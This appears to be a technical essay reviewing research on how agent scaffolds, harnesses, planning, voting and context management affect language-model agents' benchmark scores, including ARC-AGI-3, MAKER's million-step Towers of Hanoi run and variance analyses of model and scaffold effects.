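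The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to carry forward in its visible notes. Astra's notes were compact. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed three changes to the game's mechanisms in order. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

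The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but ARC Prize also reports both harnesses at each setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, but chance can hardly explain six large gaps in the same direction. The model could clearly play these games, but something about the Standard harness kept it from playing them efficiently.

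OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already blamed the harness in July. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize replied that its standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to report results from both harnesses.

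Neither result shows how much compaction contributes by itself, because both harness changes happened together. With no reasoning effort, the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the model produces no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to preserve, so most of that gain would come from compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation. Retained reasoning may matter more at higher settings.

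OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations. The Standard harness may therefore take away something Astra has learned to rely on, and the adapter may restore it rather than simply repair a poor memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b similarly failed at the MD5 calculation when Pai and Xian removed its earlier reasoning. A model trained to work from its own notes might show a smaller gap.

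Astra gained 36 points at maximum effort and the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25, but Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by just over half. The two models also played different sets of games. For both reasons, we can't tell from these figures whether context management helps stronger or weaker models more.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on ARC Prize's own test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so the newer model was far ahead even without its developer's context management.

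## Can dividing a task into planned steps remove the limit?

Notes, summaries and searches bring information back when an agent needs it. Planner-executor scaffolds, in which one model call plans and others carry out the steps, are meant to reduce how much information the agent needs at any one time.

For Mei Davis, the planner might write four steps: find her account, look up the order, calculate how much each request would save her, and process the one that saves more. The scaffold then includes the whole plan in every executor prompt or gives the executor one step at a time. The executor doesn't have to keep track of the comparison while looking up the order, because the plan lists it as a later step.

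In the simplest version, the plan is made only once. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), the planner is given the goal and a screenshot of the opening web page, and its plan stays the same while the executor takes up to 30 actions. This is risky because the plan has to rely on guesses about anything the screenshot doesn't show. Davis's plan, for example, assumes that the shop has a cheaper pet bed in stock, which nobody has checked.

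*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to call the model again after each step to decide whether to continue with the plan, write a new one or stop. In *PreFlect* (2026), the agent replans only when progress stalls or the plan proves unworkable. This requires fewer model calls, but the agent has to detect these problems.

### A million steps without an error

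The most extreme way to divide a task is to make every step a new model call that receives the current state and almost nothing of what came before. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system called MAKER. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. When leading reasoning models have to write out the whole solution in a single call, they manage five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but fail almost completely with more.

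Each MAKER call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current state, written as three lists of disks from bottom to top. Under the strategy, if the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, the model moves disk 1 to the next peg, with the first peg following the third. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

With four disks, for example, a call might receive the state [4, 3, 2], [1], [ ] and the previous move, which was of disk 1. The only legal move of a different disk is to put disk 2 on the empty peg. The call returns this move and the new state, [4, 3], [1], [2]. The scaffold passes both to the next call and discards the rest of the output.

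A new call doesn't see old mistakes in reasoning, so they can't influence it, which removes the usual route for self-conditioning. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per step hardly changed as they added disks. But an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and one wrong state would spoil everything after it. MAKER therefore makes several calls for each step and takes a vote among their answers, accepting the first answer to lead every other by *k* votes.

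For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, and set *k* to 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. More advanced reasoning models had similar error rates on single steps, so their higher cost would have brought little benefit.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains *w* wrong votes, it must contain *w* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

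*p*^(*w* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*w*

If every vote in the sequence had gone the other way, the wrong answer would have won, and the probability of that is

(1 − *p*)^(*w* + *k*) × *p*^*w*

Dividing the first by the second gives (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*, whatever *w* is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer beats the wrong one. As a probability, that is

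P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99, the odds are 99^*k* to 1. Raising the probability for one step to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake:

| Lead needed, *k* | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
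| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer, so a task could become ten times longer and need at most one more vote of lead. Under the ordinary horizon formula, the same increase in length requires an error rate ten times lower. The number of calls is also moderate. A step needs about *k* / (2*p* − 1) votes on average, or 4.1 for *k* = 4, which is about 4.3 million calls for the whole puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error in 1,000 steps. At that rate, the voting formula gives a 99.9% chance of an error-free run with *k* = 3, so the perfect run was expected.

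Voting also depends on small steps. If one call made 1,000 moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and solving the puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much at *p* = 0.99, according to the researchers' cost formula.

The same formula shows that voting does harm when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If *p* = 0.4, a single call is right 40% of the time, but the winner of a vote with *k* = 3 is right only 23% of the time. With *k* = 10, that falls to 2%. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers, but it still has to be the most common.

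A high average *p* isn't enough either. *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that majority voting loses its advantage when errors are highly correlated. For repeated calls with the same prompt, correlated errors mean that some steps have a much lower *p* than others.

There were signs of this even in the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on one or two steps at most. When they repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, both were wrong considerably more often. MAKER therefore rejects badly formatted replies and replies longer than 750 tokens, since such replies are often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

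One step still took 18 votes. Some calls misread the third peg's list and treated disk 14, at the bottom, as the top disk, so they moved disk 13 onto that peg. The correct answer eventually won, perhaps with some luck. The mistaken calls put disk 13 in different places in the new list, so MAKER counted their votes as two different answers. If they had all written the same list, one wrong answer would have received all their votes.

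### What people supplied

The run shows that a small model can follow instructions for a million steps. But Meyerson and colleagues had already done much of the work:

- They divided the puzzle into single moves, and they knew how many it would take.
- They wrote the strategy into every prompt.
- They chose a state format that contains everything the next call needs, including the previous move, without which the strategy doesn't work.
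- They wrote a check that rejects any state in which the disks 1 to 20 don't each appear exactly once.
- They knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure *p* on a sample and choose the model and *k* before the full run.

They say they wanted to test execution separately from the ability to devise a strategy, and they acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle without a language model. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1 mini also had to divide the problem itself. With enough votes, it solved all multiplications of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. This is a start, but multiplication is easy to split up by known methods.

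The state format is harder to get right for most agent tasks than for a puzzle, where the position contains almost everything the next call needs. In Davis's case, the shop's database contains her order but not her wish to save as much as possible. If the scaffold's designer left that wish out of the state, every call would lack it, and the calls might vote unanimously for the wrong request.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

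In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on a puzzle with far fewer steps. In Checkers Jumping, *N* red pieces stand at the left end of a row and *N* blue pieces at the right, with one empty cell between them. The two colours have to change places. A piece can slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. The solution takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when *N* = 13. The prompt again included a strategy that always works.

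Pushkin and Abbé ran each puzzle 50 times with two OpenAI models. They compared single fresh calls, fresh calls with votes (*k* = 3), and their own method, LEAD, which looks several steps ahead when the calls disagree. The percentages of puzzles solved were:

| Model | Size | Moves | Single calls | With votes | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
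| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle of size 14, none of size 15 and nearly all of size 16. The number of steps was therefore not the main problem, because success would then have fallen steadily as the puzzle grew. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. A puzzle that contains one of these steps is practically impossible to solve with voting.

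An average can easily hide such a step. Suppose two models each get 99.6% of 195 steps right, so a test that reports average step accuracy would score them the same. The first is equally accurate on every step, and with *k* = 3 it would almost always finish. The second is right 99.9% of the time on 194 steps but only 40% of the time on the last one, and with the same *k* it would finish in 23% of runs.

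The hard steps also differ between models, so they aren't simply the difficult parts of the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé compared where the errors fell at size 13 and found much larger differences between models than between repeated samples from the same model. They suggest that combining several models could help, since one may get steps right that another gets wrong, but they did not test this.

LEAD first samples several independent answers from the model, 13 of them at size 13, and accepts the answer if all agree. If they don't, it has the model predict the next eight moves, starting both from the current board and from the one before. It discards any prediction that contradicts the moves already made, takes the answer for the current step from each of the rest, and continues until one answer leads by three votes.

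Starting earlier helps because a step can be easier when the model predicts the steps before it first. At size 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right in 50% of eight-move predictions that began with that step, 74% of those that began one step earlier, and all of those that began two steps earlier. When LEAD used only the current board, o4-mini's success at size 13 fell from 76% to 0%. A fresh call can therefore lose useful context as well as harmful context.

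LEAD uses many tokens and doesn't always solve more puzzles than plain voting. For o4-mini at size 13, it used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. Qwen3-235B solved every puzzle of size 14 with plain voting but only 84% with LEAD. LEAD also fails if all the first answers contain the same mistake. To make this less likely for GPT-5.2 at size 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70.

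The hard steps were hard because the models made mistakes when they wrote down the new board, even though they had usually chosen the right move. O4-mini tended to leave out a red piece in a long row of identical Rs, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The Towers of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces.

They did not test MAKER's rejection of suspicious replies, and they doubt that it could catch an error the model makes with confidence. In this puzzle it probably could, because a check that counts the pieces would reject a board with too many or too few, much as MAKER's check rejects a missing disk. An ordinary agent could also have a program update the board, so the model only has to choose the move. Part of the hard-step problem may therefore come from making the model update the board itself.

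Other consistent mistakes would remain, because dividing a task into fresh calls removes the need to carry a long history but doesn't correct a systematic error on a single step. The GPT-4o agent that exchanged one item before collecting the full list had the shop's policy in its prompt. If a model misreads such a policy every time, a simple format check won't catch the error, and ten calls will produce the same wrong action.

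### Choosing an action from a list or a template

A single step can also be hard because there are many possible actions. The prompt can list every action the agent can take, such as "move apple to desk". Alternatively, it can give templates, or schemas, such as "move [object] to [object]", for the model to fill in. Schemas keep the prompt short, but the model has to work out which combinations make sense.

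Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, compared action lists with schemas using 16 models on 100 tasks per environment. In ALFWorld's household tasks, where about 35 actions are available at a time, lists beat schemas by 33 points on average. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with about 500 available actions and 26 schemas, schemas led by 8 points. Two models have identical SciWorld results, which may be a copying error, but leaving one of them out only lowers the average lead to about 7 points.

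The researchers conclude that schemas start to work better than a list of actions somewhere between 35 and 500 actions. But the two environments differ in much more than the number of actions, so the researchers also added useless actions to ALFWorld's list until it had 1,024 entries. All the models whose results they show did worse with the longer lists. Models that were good at filling in schemas, such as Kimi K2, could then do better with schemas than with the list. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 handled schemas so poorly that they did better even with the list of 1,024 actions.

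The crossover therefore depends on the model. Even in SciWorld, three of the 16 models did better with lists, including GPT-5 mini by 15.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with schemas in SciWorld (69.1 against 60.2), but in ALFWorld schemas reduced its success rate from 87% to 27%. This was the largest drop of any model, and it moved Sonnet from first place to below Kimi K2, which scored 35% with schemas. Changing how actions are presented can therefore change which model looks best.

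To explain these results, Xu and colleagues propose that a model has a fixed "cognitive bandwidth" and fails when the combined load of understanding the situation, planning, filling in schemas and deciding exceeds it. They describe this as a way of thinking about the results, and they measure neither the loads nor the bandwidth. The comparison shows that schemas replace one burden with another, but it doesn't show that both draw on a single limited resource.

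### Plans in realistic work

Even with a good plan, agents still fail most tasks on real websites. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live sites. With these plans, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano succeeded in 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3%. The plans had only about three steps each. If GPT-5 nano was equally likely to complete each step, it completed about 73% of the steps it attempted.

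About a third of the agent's actions changed nothing on the page, and a tenth of its failures involved repeating the same action more than three times. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this partly to poor state tracking. The agent can learn from a plan what to do next, but not whether its last click worked.

When GPT-5 nano had to write its own plan, one round of replanning substantially improved its results. The new plans resembled the human ones less than the first plans had, but the agent had seen the site by then and completed more of the steps. This supports replanning, though the evidence comes from three inexpensive models, and one of them, GPT-5 nano, also judged whether the agents had succeeded.

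Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that agents often don't follow their own plans. Three models wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the prompt. The share of runs that completed the planned steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the benchmark, and fell sharply for longer plans. These figures are rough, since two people who checked a sample often disagreed about whether the agent had kept to its plan. It can also be sensible for an agent to abandon a bad plan.

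Including the plan in the prompt made little difference to the success rate. In twelve comparisons with the same loop without a plan, the rate rose in six and fell in six. The largest gain was 4.4 percentage points.

Scaffolds that enforce the plan did better in many cases. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 48% of tasks with the plan as text and 84% when the scaffold divided the task into subgoals and assigned them to separate workers. A scaffold that tried several plans and kept the best result reached 92%, but it had the advantage of several attempts. With three retries, the subgoal scaffold reached 96%.

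Oota and colleagues also compared plans that never change with plans that the agent can revise after every step. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 fixed | DeepSeek-V4 revised | Qwen3.6 fixed | Qwen3.6 revised | Gemma 4 fixed | Gemma 4 revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 55.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
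| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 37.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 37.2 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Revising the plan helped all three models in ALFWorld, where an agent has to search rooms for objects without knowing where they are. Elsewhere the results were mixed. On software repair, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 did clearly worse when they could change the plan. Each time a model revises, it may replace a good plan with a worse one. DeepSeek-V4 did better with revision on all four benchmarks, although three of the gains are small enough to be chance.

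Recognizing a good plan before trying it is also hard. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded (the correlation was never above 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's plans received an average rating of 2.84 in the ordinary loop, where the agent solved 48% of the tasks. In the scaffold that tried several plans, the average rating was only 2.53, but the agent solved 91% of the tasks.

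## How much do an agent's results depend on the scaffold rather than the model?

If one agent solves 40% of a set of tasks and another solves 70%, the second may have a better model, a better scaffold, or a model and scaffold that happen to suit each other, or it may have been lucky. To separate these causes, researchers run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, ideally more than once, and estimate how much of the variation in scores each cause accounts for.

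### Dividing up the scores

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on run *r* as a sum:

*y*ₘₕᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕᵣ

The average of all the scores is μ. The model effect α is how far a model's average lies above or below μ, and the scaffold effect β is the same measure for a scaffold. The interaction γ is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting μ, α and β, so it reflects how well the two suit each other. The last term, ε, is the noise from one run to the next.

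Here is an invented example without noise:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Average | 50 | 67.5 | 58.75 |

Model A is 3.75 points below the overall average, and scaffold 1 is 8.75 points below it. If these effects simply added, model A would score 58.75 − 3.75 − 8.75 = 46.25 in scaffold 1. It scores 40, so the interaction is −6.25. In a two-by-two table, the interaction has the same size in every cell and differs only in sign.

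To find each cause's share of the variation, we square its effect in each cell and add up the four squares:

| Cause | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 × 3.75² = 56.25 | 11% |
| Scaffold | 4 × 8.75² = 306.25 | 59% |
| Interaction | 4 × 6.25² = 156.25 | 30% |

The scaffold has by far the largest share, but it adds the same 17.5 points to both models' scores, so it can't change which model scores higher. Without the interaction, model B would lead by 7.5 points in both scaffolds. The interaction adds 12.5 points to that lead in scaffold 1, making it 20, and subtracts 12.5 in scaffold 2, where model B trails by 5.

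Only noise, or an interaction between model and scaffold that is larger than the difference between the models, can make a forecast of which model does better wrong. Noise can also look like an interaction. If each score came from 100 tasks, model A's 5-point lead in scaffold 2 would have a standard error of more than 6 points.

The shares also depend on which models are compared. Suppose we replace model A with a weaker model that scores 30 points lower in both scaffolds, at 10 and 40. The better scaffold still adds 17.5 points on average, and the interaction is still 6.25 points. But the scaffold's share falls from 59% to 16%, and the model's rises from 11% to 75%. So there is no general answer to what share of agents' results comes from the scaffold.

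### Studies that find large effects

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are about equally capable. Its most striking figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models on nine benchmarks. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of 50 software-repair tasks in a scaffold called SWE-Agent but 34% in one called HAL Generalist. With the same change of scaffold, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 percentage points.

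A difference of 34 points is 17 tasks, which is too many to attribute to chance. But it is unclear how many models ran in both scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues give gaps for three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analysed HAL's data, lists 24 models and 26 model-scaffold pairs for these tasks, so only two models ran in both scaffolds. One of the three gaps may compare different reasoning settings, which Hardy and colleagues count as separate models, or the data may have changed between the two analyses.

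Even if all three gaps are accurate, they may reflect one scaffold's weaknesses more than the effect of scaffolds in general. HAL Generalist has to serve many kinds of task, as its name suggests. If GPT-5 solves only 6 of 50 tasks with it but 23 with another scaffold, HAL Generalist is probably hindering the model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with three models in three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, twice each. The minimal scaffold can't shorten the history, retry failed tool calls or recover from errors. The improved one does the first two and has simpler tool descriptions. The full one also checks each step, looks for repeated actions and can go back to an earlier state. The percentages solved were:

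| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

By the method above, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation among these nine averages and the model for 3%. The remaining 9% is a mix of noise and interaction between scaffold and model. The researchers report that scores varied 7.8 times as much across scaffolds as across models.

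The study's design makes such a result likely, because the researchers picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately left useful parts out of one scaffold. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

They also count six reversals in the models' order out of nine possible comparisons, and take this as evidence of interaction. Six is the most that three models in three scaffolds can produce. But if the models were equally good and chance alone set their order in each scaffold, all six reversals would occur 47% of the time. The order was unstable, perhaps because the models differed so little.

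The evidence from τ-bench is weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Switching scaffolds changed a model's success rate by as much as 26.7 percentage points, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last in another. However, each success rate comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

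The researchers attribute 2.9% of the variance to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model, and they rely only on the scaffold's share being larger. Even that ordering is uncertain. If neither affected the results, the scaffold would still account for about 1.7% of the variance by chance and the model about 1.1%, on average (both somewhat less if the tasks differ in difficulty), because there are four scaffolds and only three models.

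In ComtradeBench's main experiment, an agent has to download trade records from a simulated data service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates, clean them up and submit them. In the original scaffold, ordinary program code retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. On one task, run under five sets of random conditions, seven models submitted identical, correct data. When the models had to do this work themselves, four got a perfect score of 1, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

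This is a very strong interaction without any reversal, because the original scaffold closed the largest gap the scale allows, but it did so by doing nearly all of the work itself. Under the benchmark's original scoring, which didn't check the data against the right answers, a script with no language model scored 96.8, while Kimi and Claude agents each scored 97.5.

### Studies that find small effects

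METR, a research organization, measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. In February 2026 it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI optimized for their own models. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in its Triframe scaffold and in Codex. Triframe uses some model calls to propose actions and others to rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action.

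METR then used a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating both time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was more likely the better scaffold for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result, so the token limit doesn't seem to have held it back.

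METR concludes that the choice between these scaffolds doesn't make a huge difference. That seems fair, though failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. The better scaffold may also depend on the model, since in METR's preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore compared Claude Code and Codex with whichever of its own scaffolds suited the model better.

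Software repair gives a similar picture when all the scaffolds work. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, with one counted attempt at each. One of the scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, gives the model nothing but a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The percentages solved were:

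| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold hardly mattered for the two stronger models. Their order reversed in Pi, but only 0.6 points separated them there. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in either of the other scaffolds.

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a scaffold to help. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, but Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. A weaker model may therefore depend more on the scaffold than a stronger one, although the evidence is one model's low score in one scaffold.

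The choice of scaffold can affect an agent's token use much more than its success rate. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. In Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, two models each attempted 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. For the same model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from chance. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The pattern of failures also depended on the scaffold rather than the model, since each scaffold showed the same pattern with both models.

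### How 0.3% and a quarter can both be right

Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance in their results to the scaffold and 2.7% to the model. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They attribute 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to their interaction and 18% to noise between runs. So the scaffold seems almost irrelevant in the first study but accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the second, if we include the interaction.

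The two studies disagree mostly because they break down variation in different things. SWE-Bench Pro V2's percentages describe variation among 5,778 single attempts, each of which either succeeded or failed. The choice of task accounts for 32% of that variation, and none of these factors explains another 65%. MedicalHarness's percentages describe variation among averages over whole sets of tasks, in which much of the luck of single attempts has cancelled out.

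When we apply the second method to the nine averages from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model accounts for 80% of the variation, the scaffold for 9%, and their interaction, which includes any noise left in the averages, for 11%. The scaffold and interaction together account for about 20%, close to the medical figure, compared with 0.65% under the first method on the same data. The 0.65% figure is the relevant one for predicting whether an agent will fix a particular bug, and the 20% figure for comparing benchmark scores.

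The medical results also vary widely by type of task. The scaffold and interaction together account for 40% of the variation on questions about long patient histories. Noise alone accounts for 40% on work with large sets of clinical data, where agents rarely succeed.

On the browser tasks, in which agents deal with insurance denials and similar paperwork, which of two models did better seemed to depend on the scaffold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 26% of the tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex, while Gemma 4 completed 10% and 11%, respectively. However, when Wang and colleagues compared the best scaffold with the second-best for each of 20 combinations of model and task type, only two gaps were clearly larger than chance would explain, both for gpt-oss-120b in Claude Code.

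### Whether the agent finishes at all

Much of the difference between the medical scaffolds comes from runs that never produced an answer. Wang and colleagues found that, on calculations and questions about patient histories, how often a model gave a usable answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On the questions that a model had answered in all five scaffolds, the scores differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. The scores may be this close partly because questions that a model can answer in every scaffold are probably easier.

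The model Qwen3.6 ran out of time in 50 of its 96 calculation runs in the ZeroClaw scaffold, but usually gave an answer in Codex and Claude Code. So a poor scaffold can greatly worsen an agent's results by keeping it from finishing. The choice seems to matter much less among scaffolds that let the model finish. This would explain why METR found little difference between four well-made scaffolds, while the HAL gaps were large.

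A scaffold that works for one kind of task may fail at another. The scaffolds Pi and OpenCode both did well with strong models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where each task had a 50-minute limit and the models had context windows of a million tokens. But in *CEO-BENCH*, agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, and Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) found in early runs that neither scaffold managed context reliably enough for such long simulations. The scaffolds probably had much less history to manage on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

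The researchers therefore built a simple scaffold for CEO-Bench. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the history and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Claude Fable 5 did better in this scaffold than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in it than in Codex. The agents took far fewer turns per simulated day in Claude Code and Codex. The researchers suspect this is because those scaffolds' instructions are written for software work, but they did not test that explanation.

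The size of the effect is hard to estimate because results on this benchmark vary widely from run to run. In the simple scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two.

### Does the order of the models survive?

Someone choosing a model needs to know whether a ranking from one scaffold will hold in another. Hardy and colleagues address this with HAL's data. They use "reliability", on a scale from 0 to 1, to mean how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the evaluation under other conditions, rather than how consistently an agent performs.

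On the nine benchmarks, the reliability of the ranking was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore rank the tested agents very reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is better in general.

With so many tasks that differences between tasks average out, their formula for ranking models becomes

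reliability = *V*(model) / (*V*(model) + *V*(interaction) / *n*)

where *V* stands for variance and *n* is the number of scaffolds. The scaffold's own effect does not appear, for the same reason as in the example with two models, since it raises or lowers all of them equally. Suppose the interaction has the same variance as the models. The reliability is then 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four, and no number of extra tasks can raise it further. In HAL's data, even unlimited extra tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, it would rise from 0.148 to just 0.153.

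Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely model rankings from two different scaffolds agree. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming. Where agreement is very low, no test that gives each model a single score can predict the models' order in both scaffolds.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and many models ran in only one. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from nearly 0 to 0.58. The evidence that models keep a fairly similar order across scaffolds is much clearer for CORE-Bench Hard, where the interval starts at 0.63.

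Two scaffolds may also get the same average score by solving different tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model in the scaffold it will later use. The model attempts tasks with the scaffold's tools, and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. Along with general skills, the model can learn details of that scaffold, such as tool names, the file-editing format and how much of the history stays in view. It may then do worse in a different scaffold that is just as good. This is an interaction in the formula for the scores, and it may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores in the harness with its developer's context management.

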